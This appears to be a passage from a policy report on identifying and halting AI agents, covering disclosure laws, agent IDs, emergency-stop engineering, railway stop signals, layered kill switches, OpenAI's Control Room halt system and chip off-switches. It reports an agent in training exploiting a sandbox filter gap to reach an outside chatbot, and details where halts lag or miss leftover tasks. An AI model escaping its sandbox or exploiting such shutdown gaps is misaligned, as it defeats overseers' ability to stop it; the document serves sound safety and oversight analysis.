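Several governments require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Far fewer rules let people find out who is responsible for it, and under those rules they generally learn which company is behind a product, not who operates a particular agent.

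| Rule | Main requirement | Does it identify anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Since 2 August 2026, providers must ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious | No |
| EU register of high-risk AI | From 2 December 2027, providers of most systems in listed high-risk uses must register them | The provider |
| China's labelling rules | Since 1 September 2025, services must label AI-generated content | The service provider, by a name or code in the file's hidden data |
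| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary advice from January 2026 to give each agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person or unit | Yes, but mainly within the organisation |
| California's bot law | Since July 2019, nobody may use a bot to deceive people about its artificial nature in order to sell something or influence a vote | No |
| Utah's AI law | Since May 2024, a business must disclose that it is using generative AI if a customer clearly asks | No |

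Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. EU lawmakers delayed this duty until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market in August. China requires providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion to file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. Each filing covers a whole service, however many agents run on it.

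Most of these rules would not help the hotel in Lisbon. If the travel assistant phoned reception, Article 50 would entitle the clerk to know that the caller was a machine, but not which company ran it. If the assistant booked through the website, no person would be talking to it, so the duty would probably not apply. To help the hotel, a rule would need to cover dealings between machines and require a way to reach the operator.

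### Who could make an ID worth having

Websites can refuse agents that lack an ID, but at present they often refuse agents with IDs too. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents from pages with advertising on sites that newly join its network. Verification no longer gets a bot past every such block. A verified bot can be admitted if the site's owner has chosen to allow its category, while unverified bots remain blocked by default.

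Operators would have more reason to identify their agents if websites offered something in return. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could build interfaces for agents and require an ID to use them. Such interfaces tend to work better for agents than clicking through pages. Websites that refuse agents outright can also lose visitors. PPC Land cites research by Rutgers and Wharton which found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers. Crawlers are not shopping agents, but a small hotel that blocked agents might lose bookings in the same way, while Amazon can turn them away at less risk.

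Payment networks have more influence, because an agent that browses anonymously still has to pay. In October 2025 Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses signed web requests to help shops recognise approved agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay requires agents to register before they can pay through it. Neither scheme can easily exclude an agent such as Comet, which can work inside a customer's browser and use her saved card. The networks could instead favour registered agents, for example by declining fewer of their payments or protecting shops when a customer disputes one.

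Hadfield and colleagues would go further and limit agents' access to payment systems, and set up procedures for freezing the accounts of rogue agents. They acknowledge that strict limits could drive agents to cryptocurrencies, where nobody checks identity and payments are hard to reverse.

Liability currently favours anonymity, because nobody can collect damages from an operator they can't find. A legislature could give banks and shops a reason to ask for IDs by making them bear the loss if they let an unidentified agent make a large payment. Insurers could also encourage the use of IDs. Since January 2026, standard US policy forms have let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover, and an insurer that does cover it could require signed IDs and good records. That would influence established companies far more than people who would not buy insurance anyway.

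### Privacy, small developers and gatekeepers

A hotel that uses IDs to recognise bad agents could also use them to track well-behaved customers. Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs to the cookies that track people across websites. They think the risk would grow if people kept the same assistant for years, since its record could reveal a lot about its user. Advertisers or political campaigns could then try to influence that particular assistant. Websites might also rank users by what their agents' IDs reveal, and wrongly turn some away because they resemble people who caused trouble.

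Hadfield and colleagues propose to limit tracking with pairwise pseudonyms, so that an agent uses a different pseudonym with each party it deals with. A registry would know the person or company behind the pseudonyms, and a neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through due process if the agent caused harm. They believe industry could start without new legislation.

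Someone would still hold the names, though. Chan and colleagues point out that an attacker could steal a database of them and that an overreaching government could demand it. Due process would do little to protect people in a country without independent courts, where a compulsory registry could show the authorities what millions of people ask their assistants to do. Keeping less data and deleting it sooner would probably protect people better than a promise to guard it.

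Limiting the rule to high-stakes actions would considerably reduce the data. Hadfield and colleagues note that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and would likewise ask for more identification from agents that open accounts, rent AI chips or make biological materials. An agent that compares hotel prices could remain anonymous. Criminals might respond by splitting one large payment into many small ones, as money launderers do, so banks would have to check totals as well as single transactions. Chan and colleagues foresee pressure to attach more information to IDs once they exist.

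Free, automatic certificates would spare small developers the cost of an ID but would not give them a reputation. If shops admitted only agents with a long clean record, new developers could not earn one. Starting newcomers with slower access or lower spending limits would let them build a record without exposing shops to large losses.

The dispute over Comet lends some support to the objection about gatekeepers. Amazon has cited security, but it has also made the commercial complaint that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. Cloudflare has a different kind of power. It calls the loss of trusted status across its network "a deterrent with teeth",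 and one of its employees co-wrote the draft standard for signed requests.

An open standard with several competing issuers would reduce any one company's control over who gets an ID, but a dominant shop could still refuse agents that have one. A law requiring agents to identify themselves could also forbid large platforms from rejecting an agent merely because it belongs to a competitor, and give operators a way to appeal. Without some such protection, companies will have the same reason Perplexity had not to declare its agent.

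## What makes an emergency stop reliable?

An emergency stop works even if nobody knows whose machine it is, so something similar could help stop AI agents that have no ID or a false one. Factories and railways have used such stops for generations, and their rules and accidents show fairly clearly what makes a stop reliable.

### What the red button must do

Two international standards set most of the rules for emergency stops on machinery. ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, third edition, 2015) specifies what the stop must do, and IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers the electrical equipment.

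ISO 13850 requires that a single human action be enough to start an emergency stop. If a worker's sleeve catches in a robot arm's gripper, stopping the arm can't require a password or a supervisor's approval. The stop must work at all times and override every other function, whether the arm is running its normal program or a technician is teaching it a new one. The only functions it must not interfere with are other protective ones, such as fire suppression or a mechanism for freeing a trapped person.

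Once someone has pressed the button, the arm must stay stopped, even if it receives a start command, until a person deliberately resets it. Resetting must not restart the arm. According to Control Design, a trade magazine, that takes a separate, intentional command. This matters because the person who releases the button may not be able to see a colleague still reaching into the machine.

ISO 13850 also requires emergency stops to be designed so that people can press them without first considering the consequences. Engineers must consider the consequences in advance and make sure that stopping creates no additional hazards.

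Each button has a span of control, the predetermined section of machinery that it stops. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the standard, this can be part of a machine, a whole machine or a group of machines. The spans of different buttons may overlap. In the bakery, a button that stopped only the arm might leave a conveyor pushing crates into the trapped worker. A button that also shut down the ovens would ruin a batch of bread each time, so staff might hesitate to use it.

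Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop may supplement other safeguards but not replace them. A fence around the arm protects people who haven't noticed any danger, whereas the button helps only after someone has noticed, decided to act and reached it. The button also doesn't count as protection against an unexpected start, so a worker should disconnect and lock the arm's power supply before climbing in to clean it. The standard doesn't apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

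### Three ways to stop a robot arm

IEC 60204-1 divides stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms for factories, uses all three on the same machine.

A category 0 stop cuts a robot arm's power immediately. Every joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may swing off its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. The company uses this stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault in its safety controls. Relying on the controls for a smoother stop would be risky in those cases.

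A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the arm slows along its path, then cuts the power as soon as the arm stops. The red button on these robots triggers this kind of stop. An arm carrying a heavy crate is less likely to hit something if it slows under control.

In a category 2 stop, the arm also slows under control but keeps its power and holds its position. This suits routine interruptions, such as a person stepping into the robot's working area, because the arm can resume quickly. But a powered arm could still move if something went wrong. Leuze, a manufacturer of safety sensors, notes that emergency stops use only categories 0 and 1.

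An emergency stop may have to leave some equipment running. ISO 13850 gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which holds a piece of metal in place while a machine works on it. If the stop cut the magnet's power too soon, the piece could fly off.

### Why a stop needs testing

A broken stop button usually looks like a working one, so if the switch behind it has jammed, people may not notice until there is an emergency. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a stop will not work when someone needs it.

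Suppose a stop suffers one such failure per million hours on average, or one in about 114 years. That is roughly the worst rate permitted at "performance level d", the grade to which the inspection company TÜV Rheinland certified the Universal Robots safety functions. Suppose also that a test finds every fault and that a technician repairs it at once. Just after a test, the chance that the stop is broken is zero. It then rises almost in a straight line, reaching the failure rate times the test interval just before the next test. An emergency can come at any moment in between, so the average chance is half that final value:

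average probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

With yearly tests, the interval is 8,760 hours and the result is 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0044, which means the stop would fail in roughly one emergency in 230. With monthly tests of the same equipment, the interval is 730 hours and the result is about 0.00037, or one in 2,700.

An emergency stop that is never tested can't be relied on, however good its parts are. Even if its failure rate is only one per million hours, the chance that it is broken keeps rising and reaches about one in twelve after ten years. Without tests, the owner also can't know whether the true rate is a hundred times higher.

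The quality of the test matters as much as its frequency. Suppose a monthly test checks that the button sends its signal but not that the arm stops, and so misses one fault in ten. Because the missed faults accumulate, the average probability of failure over ten years is about 0.0047, slightly worse than with a thorough test once a year. A thorough test has to stop the machine, which interrupts production and gives managers a reason to postpone the test.

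A second stop helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If both are tested once a year on the same day, two independent stops would both be broken in about one emergency in 39,000. But if one failure in twenty disables both, perhaps because they share a relay, both would be broken in about one emergency in 4,100, and these shared failures would account for most of the remaining risk.

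Designers can also build an emergency stop so that a fault triggers it. In many process plants, such as refineries, the loss of power or of a signal moves the plant towards a safe state. A cut wire then causes an unnecessary shutdown instead of disabling the stop unnoticed. Perez describes this as common practice rather than a requirement of the relevant standard. OpenAI's central halt system works on the same principle, since models stop producing output if the system itself goes down.

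This arithmetic assumes random failures, so it doesn't cover sabotage. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers built it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. According to Perez, the investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### When nobody presses the button

The calculation also assumes that someone will press the button. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His clothing caught in the moving steps and tightened around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about twelve people walked past before someone called the emergency number roughly 18 minutes later. Perez recounts that two people pulled at McCluskey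 briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

The button had the legally required markings and signs. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes the transit authority, the MBTA, as saying that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency. The published accounts don't establish why nobody did. Some passers-by may not have understood what was happening, and others may not have noticed the button or may have thought it was for staff.

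The MBTA then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. In July, the same escalator caught a second rider's clothing, and the person ahead pressed the button, as WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports. The second rider suffered only a hand injury. The campaign may have helped, but so may the news coverage of McCluskey's death, and this time someone was right beside the accident.

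Transit authorities have sometimes been reluctant to advertise the emergency stop buttons on escalators, partly because an abrupt stop can make riders fall. Officials in Washington once chose not to publicise theirs because they feared pranksters would press them. According to Perez, they ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

Trained people also fail to stop dangerous operations. Airline pilots are supposed to break off a landing if the approach becomes unstable, but Perez cites Flight Safety Foundation research that found they do so only about 3% of the time. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, several alarms warned the control room of high pressure. The staff blamed a familiar problem with condensed liquid in the pipes, but the cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

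If people press the button in only half of emergencies, the stop fails at least half the time, and testing it monthly instead of yearly makes almost no difference. This is a strong practical reason for the standard's requirement for other safeguards. A sensor that halted the escalator when something jammed in the steps would not have depended on a passer-by pressing the button.

### When stopping creates a new danger

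A chemical reactor may contain hot, pressurized material in the middle of a reaction. If someone cuts all the power, the cooling pumps may stop while the reaction keeps producing heat. The shutdown can then cause the explosion or toxic release it was meant to prevent. Perez calls the alternative a sequenced shutdown, in which operators and automatic systems shut down the parts of the plant in a set order.

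Plants can still have a shutdown button if it starts the right sequence. ISO 13850 lists a predetermined shutdown sequence among the appropriate ways to stop a machine. But many plant emergencies also require judgement, and US federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators". The worker who first smells a leak may not be one of them. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

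On the London Underground, an emergency stop that worked as designed frightened passengers into a dangerous escape. On 25 August 2013, smoke from a faulty motor entered a crowded train at Holland Park station, and a passenger pulled the emergency alarm just as the train was leaving. The alarm doesn't stop a train that is entirely between stations, because staff can deal with most emergencies better at a platform. But this train had moved only about five metres, so the alarm applied the emergency brake, according to *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014) by RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigator.

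The train stopped with its front carriage partly in the tunnel and its doors locked. The driver asked over the intercom what was wrong. Passengers reportedly shouted that there was a fire, but he thought he heard "there's a fight". He told the line controller that he would investigate, then left his cab. The rules did not let him open the doors before investigating, because passengers in the tunnel could have stepped onto a live rail.

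Most passengers heard no announcement and saw no staff. Over about two minutes, some 13 passengers, including children, climbed over the safety barriers between carriages to reach the platform. Staff opened one set of doors after about three minutes, and the driver opened the others about a minute later. Meanwhile, another train had stalled in the tunnel behind. There turned out to be no fire, and nobody reported an injury.

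Nobody told the driver that staff at the previous station had reported a burning smell, although the report had reached a line controller and could have helped him. He had dealt with five alarms since 2009, each reportedly involving a single handle, but this time passengers set off seven in less than three minutes. RAIB identified his lack of training for multiple alarms as an underlying factor. A stop needs to show people that it has worked and what they should do next.

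The same thing happened on a larger scale at Clapham Common station in May 2023. After an alarm stopped a smoky train partway into the tunnel, around 100 of its estimated 500 passengers got themselves out, according to RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024). Railway Gazette reports that the Underground had used Holland Park as a training example for several years, then dropped it. Staff's ability to handle a stop needs regular checks, just as the equipment does.

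A machine may also need attention to stay stopped. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to supply the air. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air slowly leaked out, the train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canada's transport ministry responded with rules on securing parked trains, including a ban on leaving locomotives attached to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on main lines.

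### False stop signals on the railways

A prankster has to stand beside an escalator to misuse its stop button, and early railway stop signals had a similar limit. Railway staff warned approaching trains with detonators, small explosive charges fixed to the rail that went off under the wheels. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required everyone on duty who was likely to be near an obstruction, including drivers, guards and gatekeepers, to carry them. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. Anyone giving a false warning had to go to the track and could stop only the trains that passed there.

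Radio removed that limit. In Poland, a "radio-stop" signal triggers the emergency brakes of trains that receive it, and in 2023 the receivers did not check who had sent it. Reuters' *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network* (2023) reported on 26 August that the domestic security agency was investigating false signals that had disrupted trains overnight. By 28 August, such signals had stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Another 25 trains stopped the next day, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*.

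Railway staff also reported hearing the Russian national anthem on their radios. Police arrested two men, one of them a serving police officer, and accused them of sending the signal three times on the Sunday morning. A leading cybersecurity website thought the incidents were most likely a prank, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). The arrests don't explain the incidents elsewhere. The problem wasn't new, either. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes a national audit that examined disruption from unauthorised radio-stop signals between 2020 and 2023.

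Ireneusz Merchel, then head of the company that runs the Polish rail network, said the false signals did not endanger anyone. In Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie polskim liniom kolejowym jeszcze rok*, he said that controllers immediately contacted the drivers to check whether the signal was genuine, and that if it wasn't, the trains set off again within minutes. These quick checks probably limited the harm, though Merchel had an interest in reassuring the public. Frequent false alarms can also make staff slower to believe a real one.

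US freight trains have a similar weakness. Many have a device on the last wagon that can apply the rear brakes when the locomotive sends a radio command. In July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA disclosed that the radio link does not properly authenticate these commands. An attacker could cause a sudden stop or make the brakes fail, according to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025). The agency knew of no attacks that had exploited the weakness.

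SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports that experts disagree about the danger. Neil Smith, one of the two researchers credited with reporting the flaw, said an attacker could remotely take control and shut down the whole national railway. Chris Butera, a CISA official, replied that an attack would require access to the tracks, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, which makes widespread attacks less feasible.

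### Who should be able to send a stop signal?

A stop signal that anyone can send is quick and hard to block. A track worker who sees a lorry stuck on a level crossing can stop the approaching trains without logging in or persuading a controller. Requiring signals to be authenticated would make it harder for pranksters to stop trains, but also for a worker whose radio key had expired. A missed stop can kill people, which is worse than the few minutes' delay a false stop may cause.

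The right balance depends partly on how much harm one false signal can do. Greater Anglia, an English train company, recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. That is a nuisance, but passengers would be much less safe if they needed a code to use the alarm. A passenger alarm directly affects only the train the culprit is on, while a false radio signal can stop many trains, possibly from far away.

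How open a stop signal should be also depends on who needs to send it. Many railway workers may have to use the Polish radio-stop in an emergency. The device at the end of an American freight train normally needs commands only from its own locomotive, so leaving the link open to others has no obvious safety benefit.

Railways can combine the two approaches. If a short halt does little harm, they can obey a stop signal at once and check it afterwards, as Polish controllers did. They can also let anyone stop one train but require authentication for a signal that stops a whole region. Restarting can safely require more authority than stopping, because a delay in restarting seldom puts anyone in danger. The chapter on halting another organisation's agent covers how to authenticate such signals for AI agents.

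Authentication doesn't prevent abuse by insiders. Whoever writes a train's software may be able to stop it without sending any signal. Zubrzycka-Wasil recounts that 30 Polish trains would not run after a company other than their manufacturer had serviced them. Hackers hired by the service company found software that could immobilise a train if, for example, it spent more than ten days at a competitor's repair site. They suspected that the manufacturer had done this to win back maintenance work, which the manufacturer has denied.

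### Why replacement takes years

Smith found the American weakness in 2012 and later learned that someone had reported it to the Association of American Railroads in 2005. According to SecurityWeek, he said the association wanted real-world proof, not just laboratory proof, which was hard to provide safely. Eric Reuter, the other researcher credited by CISA, found the flaw independently in 2018 and presented it at a security conference. Smith submitted his findings again in 2024, and the public warning followed a year later. The railways then planned to start upgrading about 70,000 devices in 2026.

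No manufacturer could have fixed the problem alone. The devices on a train have to communicate even if different companies made them, so they all use a protocol that the railroad association maintains. The weakness is in that protocol, so Siemens planned no software fix for its own devices.

The changeover is also difficult, because an attacker can still use the old signals if new receivers accept them, but receivers that reject them may ignore a genuine command from equipment that hasn't been replaced yet. A railway therefore gets the full benefit only once it has replaced every old device. Similarly, signed drone broadcasts add little while receivers must also accept unsigned ones.

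Cost further slows the move from analogue to digital radios on Poland's railways. Merchel put the price at about 200 million zlotys, mostly to be paid by the train companies. In Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*, he said the network had decided to speed up the change because of the false signals, and that every company involved in rail traffic would have to take part. Even so, the work was expected to take another year, and the train companies still had 42% of their devices to replace. Building authentication into halt messages for AI agents now would be much cheaper than adding it after thousands of companies depend on a format without it.

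## What does it take to stop an AI agent?

The stop button on a robot arm works because all of the arm's power comes through one supply. An AI agent, however, depends on several companies. A travel assistant's software, for example, may run on a cloud provider's computers and its model on the developer's computers, while hotels and banks control the accounts it uses. Any of these companies can cut off the part it controls, but the other parts may keep working.

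People rarely stop harmful AI systems. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained for analysis. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases involving agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of informational or economic harm mostly lacked legal or institutional authority. The 80% figure is rough because an incident report may not mention that somebody stopped the system.

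### Seven places to intervene

Feldgoise and colleagues divide AI kill switches into levels, from the physical infrastructure up to the software through which an agent acts. At each level, one or more "intervention owners" have technical control of the switch and can act narrowly or broadly. For example, a network company can block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. The table applies this approach to seven places where someone could stop an agent. Its speeds are rough estimates that assume someone has already found the right control and decided to use it.

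| Place | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What else it may stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own software | Operator | Before the next action | Little, if each instance has its own switch | Programs already launched, and agents with altered software |
| Model service | Developer, or a cloud company selling access | Seconds to a minute | Other agents on the same account or model | Agents that switch models or run their own |
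| Credentials | Whoever issued them | Seconds, or not until they expire | Other programs sharing the credential | Agents with other credentials |
| Tools and accounts | Website, bank or other service | At the next request | The owner's own use of the account | Everything the agent does elsewhere |
| Network | Internet provider, host or website | Seconds to minutes | Other people sharing the address or connection | Agents that change address, and work that needs no connection |
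| Host's machines | Cloud provider or owner of the computer | Seconds to minutes | Other programs on the same machine | Copies on other machines |
| Chips | Whoever issues operating licences (proposed) | Days | All computing on the chip | Chips without the switch |

The operator usually has the most precise control. The travel company's software carries out every action the model requests, so it can check a stop flag before each one and halt a single customer's session. This works only if neither the agent nor an attacker can change that software.

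Anyone further from the agent tends to have a less precise way to stop it. If the developer cancels the travel company's access to the model, every customer's session loses access, including the faulty one. The faulty session may still continue, because some operators set their software to switch to a second company's model when the first is unavailable.

Outsiders can limit what an agent does by withdrawing its credentials or freezing its accounts, without finding the computer it runs on. If a bank freezes the traveller's card, neither she nor the agent can pay with it. Withdrawing credentials is harder when an agent has stolen them. In July, OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials, which OpenAI could not cancel itself.

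A host can end a program, shut down a rented machine or suspend a customer's account. Cloud software often restarts programs that end unexpectedly, so the host must also change the setting that keeps the program running. Cutting the power to a whole data centre avoids this problem but would harm any important non-AI work there, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping the two kinds of computing apart. The host can instead unplug individual servers and use cameras or power readings to confirm that they are off.

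Even shutting down a data centre may not stop an AI agent, because the design that keeps a service running through a power cut also makes it harder to switch off. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, cites a Bloomberg report that large models run across data centres around the world to avoid any single point of failure, and that a company may not control all of them.

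The best way to stop an agent depends on the incident. To stop somebody misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking an internet address, access to the model or the software that runs the agent, or disconnecting chips. Blocking model access looks like the best starting point for an ordinary commercial agent, because the agent needs the model for every new decision and the provider already checks each customer's access.

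### OpenAI's 35-second halt

An agent has to call its model again after each result it receives. OpenAI's Control Room, the central halt system it announced in November 2026, uses these calls as checkpoints. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, explains how a halt works:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or pauses the job itself.
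2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The third step causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. The software keeps recent permissions in a temporary store, so a job can continue on a permission that Control Room has already withdrawn. A website that stores an agent's public keys has the same problem, but its copy may be a day old. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

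An agent can't escape control by disabling or tampering with Control Room, because the software then refuses all requests. However, a fault in Control Room can interrupt every research job that depends on it. That risk is acceptable in a laboratory, but in a public service the same fault could cut off every customer, including those using the model for urgent work.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and is being extended to other research, but it doesn't cover the agents OpenAI sells. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised system that already has procedures for withdrawing models and handling emergencies. The 35-second figure may therefore not apply to ChatGPT Agent.

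The figure also measures only the time after a decision to stop. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an agent in training found a gap in its sandbox's network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Control Room would help when an automatic stop fails like this, but not when the monitor misses the problem or staff judge an alert harmless, as they did in June before the Hugging Face attack.

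### What keeps running

Cutting off the model stops an agent from making new decisions, but some of its earlier decisions may still be taking effect. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes this problem for agents under test, and much of it applies to agents in public use.

Before the travel assistant stops, it may have asked a sub-agent to compare flights, scheduled a price check for two in the morning and started a script that updates bookings. It may also have saved instructions in a shared memory, which another agent could read and act on tomorrow. Any of these can continue without the agent. Stopping the agent can even set off new activity. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when the agent's regular signal stops.

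Lu's remedy is a coordinated shutdown, which depends on records made before anything goes wrong. The system that runs the agent logs each task the agent starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions those tasks use. The agent must not be able to edit this log. When a stop becomes necessary, a shutdown controller works through the log:

- It disables any task that would start when the agent goes silent. If a service has to stay up, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops.
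- It cancels running and waiting tasks, including those of sub-agents.
- It turns off schedules and removes saved instructions or settings that could restart the work.
- It revokes the access that the agent and its tasks were using.

A separate verifier then looks for running programs, waiting tasks and remaining access. In an urgent case, the controller should stop the activity first and leave the checks until later. The verifier needs its own evidence, because an agent's status page may show "stopped" when only the model has stopped. Relying on that page is the same mistake as testing that an emergency button sends its signal without checking that the robot arm halts.

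If the travel company's records don't show which of 300 running scripts the faulty assistant started, the company must either stop all 300 or risk leaving one of the assistant's scripts running. Good records would let it stop only the assistant's scripts, although someone must pay to store and protect those records.

The controller can reach only systems that the operator controls. A copy of the agent on another company's server needs a separate stop, and so does a sub-agent that a different operator runs. None of these controls can reverse completed actions. A stop can't retrieve a sent email or guarantee that a hotel will refund a booking, and Lu points out that shutdown may not undo a change to another organisation's system. Operators can reduce this risk by delaying actions that are hard to reverse. A five-minute wait before a large payment, for example, would give someone a chance to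 cancel it.

### Up to 600 actions after the stop

Suppose the travel assistant has started a script that changes hotel bookings ten times a minute. The script has its own access token for the booking system and can run without the model, so it could keep changing bookings after the model is stopped.

| Time | What happens | Changes since the model stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The script receives a token valid for 60 minutes, and the operator immediately cuts off the model | 0 |
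| 14:01 | The assistant produces no more output, but the script carries on | 10 |
| 14:20 | A hotel complains, and staff start looking for the cause | 200 |
| 14:30 | Staff find the script and could revoke its token | 300 |
| 15:00 | If nobody has revoked the token, it expires | 600 |

The largest possible number of leftover actions is the rate of action multiplied by the time until the script loses access:

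10 actions a minute × 60 minutes = 600 actions

Revoking the token at 14:30 would prevent the last 300 changes if the booking system checks with the issuer that the token is still valid. Some systems check only a token's signature and expiry time. Such a system would accept the revoked token until it expires at 15:00, so staff would have to end the script or block it from the booking system.

The operator could instead issue five-minute tokens, which would limit the script to 50 changes after the stop. This works only if the shutdown also prevents renewal. Many systems give programs a second, longer-lived token for obtaining new access tokens, and a script that has one could continue past 15:00. Limiting the script to one change a minute would cut the original 600 changes to 60, but it would also slow the script's legitimate work.

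The example is a strong argument for revoking access at the same moment as stopping the model. The script could still have made about 600 changes whether the travel company cut off the model in one second or in 35. If the company had also revoked an effective token at the same time, the script would have made almost none.

### A safe state for unfinished work

A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system causes no further harm. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems in a safe state, but Perez observes that it doesn't specify what counts as one. For an agent, that depends on the task it leaves unfinished.

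An operator could stop an agent in three ways, which correspond to the three stop categories for machinery. In the equivalent of category 0, the operator ends the agent's programs and removes its access at once, whatever it is doing. In category 1, the agent takes on no new work, and the system completes or reverses the current step before removing access. In category 2, the agent pauses but keeps its memory, open sessions and credentials, so it can resume quickly.

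Suppose the assistant has just sent a payment of 450 euros to the hotel. A category 0 stop breaks the connection before the bank replies, so the travel company doesn't know whether the money has left the account. The traveller may pay twice if the company sends the payment again, or have no room if it doesn't. A category 1 stop would wait a few seconds for the bank's reply and record it before removing access.

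Payment systems can also make an abrupt stop safer. The assistant's software can give each payment a unique reference and save it before sending the payment. After the stop, staff can use the reference to ask the bank what happened to the payment. If they resend it with the same reference, a bank that supports this method recognises the duplicate and doesn't charge the traveller again.

Stopping an agent partway through a database change raises a similar difficulty. Databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the connection drops halfway through, the database normally discards the unfinished changes. But a large job may consist of many transactions. If an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new system in batches of 100 and somebody stops it after 40 batches, 4,000 customers are in the new system and 6,000 in the old one. Each batch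 was moved correctly, but a website that reads only the new system can't find most of the customers. A safe stop would record the last finished batch, keep the old system in use and block further changes until someone completes or reverses the move.

Different companies usually handle bookings and payments, so no single transaction can cover both. The operator needs a planned way to reverse each step, such as a refund if the hotel cancels the room. The order of the steps can also make interruptions less harmful. If an agent books a new flight before cancelling the old one, stopping it in between leaves the traveller with an extra ticket rather than none.

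The category of stop should depend on the reason for it. If an attacker has taken over the assistant, an immediate stop is usually better, even if it leaves tasks half-finished, because another minute could let the attacker make another payment. A category 1 stop suits an ordinary malfunction, such as a repeated booking. A pause is enough when a customer has a question, but it is a poor response to an emergency because the agent's credentials still work and someone could restart it.

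Ordinary software should carry out a controlled stop, following steps that the operator has written and tested in advance. If a faulty agent did its own cleanup, the operator would be trusting the same judgement that caused the problem. For much the same reason, the robot arm in the last chapter cuts its power immediately when its safety controls fail.

### Off switches in chips

Most of these controls depend on a cooperative operator or host. Some researchers want to build a control into the chips, so that it would work even if the computer's owner objected. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of tiny security circuits in each AI chip. Each circuit performs some essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops when its permission runs out.

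To renew that permission, a circuit generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner. If the authority approves, it returns a digitally signed licence for that number. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, which falls by one with every operation the circuit authorises. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip holds only the authority's public key, so taking it apart would not reveal the secret key needed to make new licences.

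Having many circuits is meant to make tampering harder, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts of the chip they control. Petrie calculates that 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each would add about 0.5% to the transistor count of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

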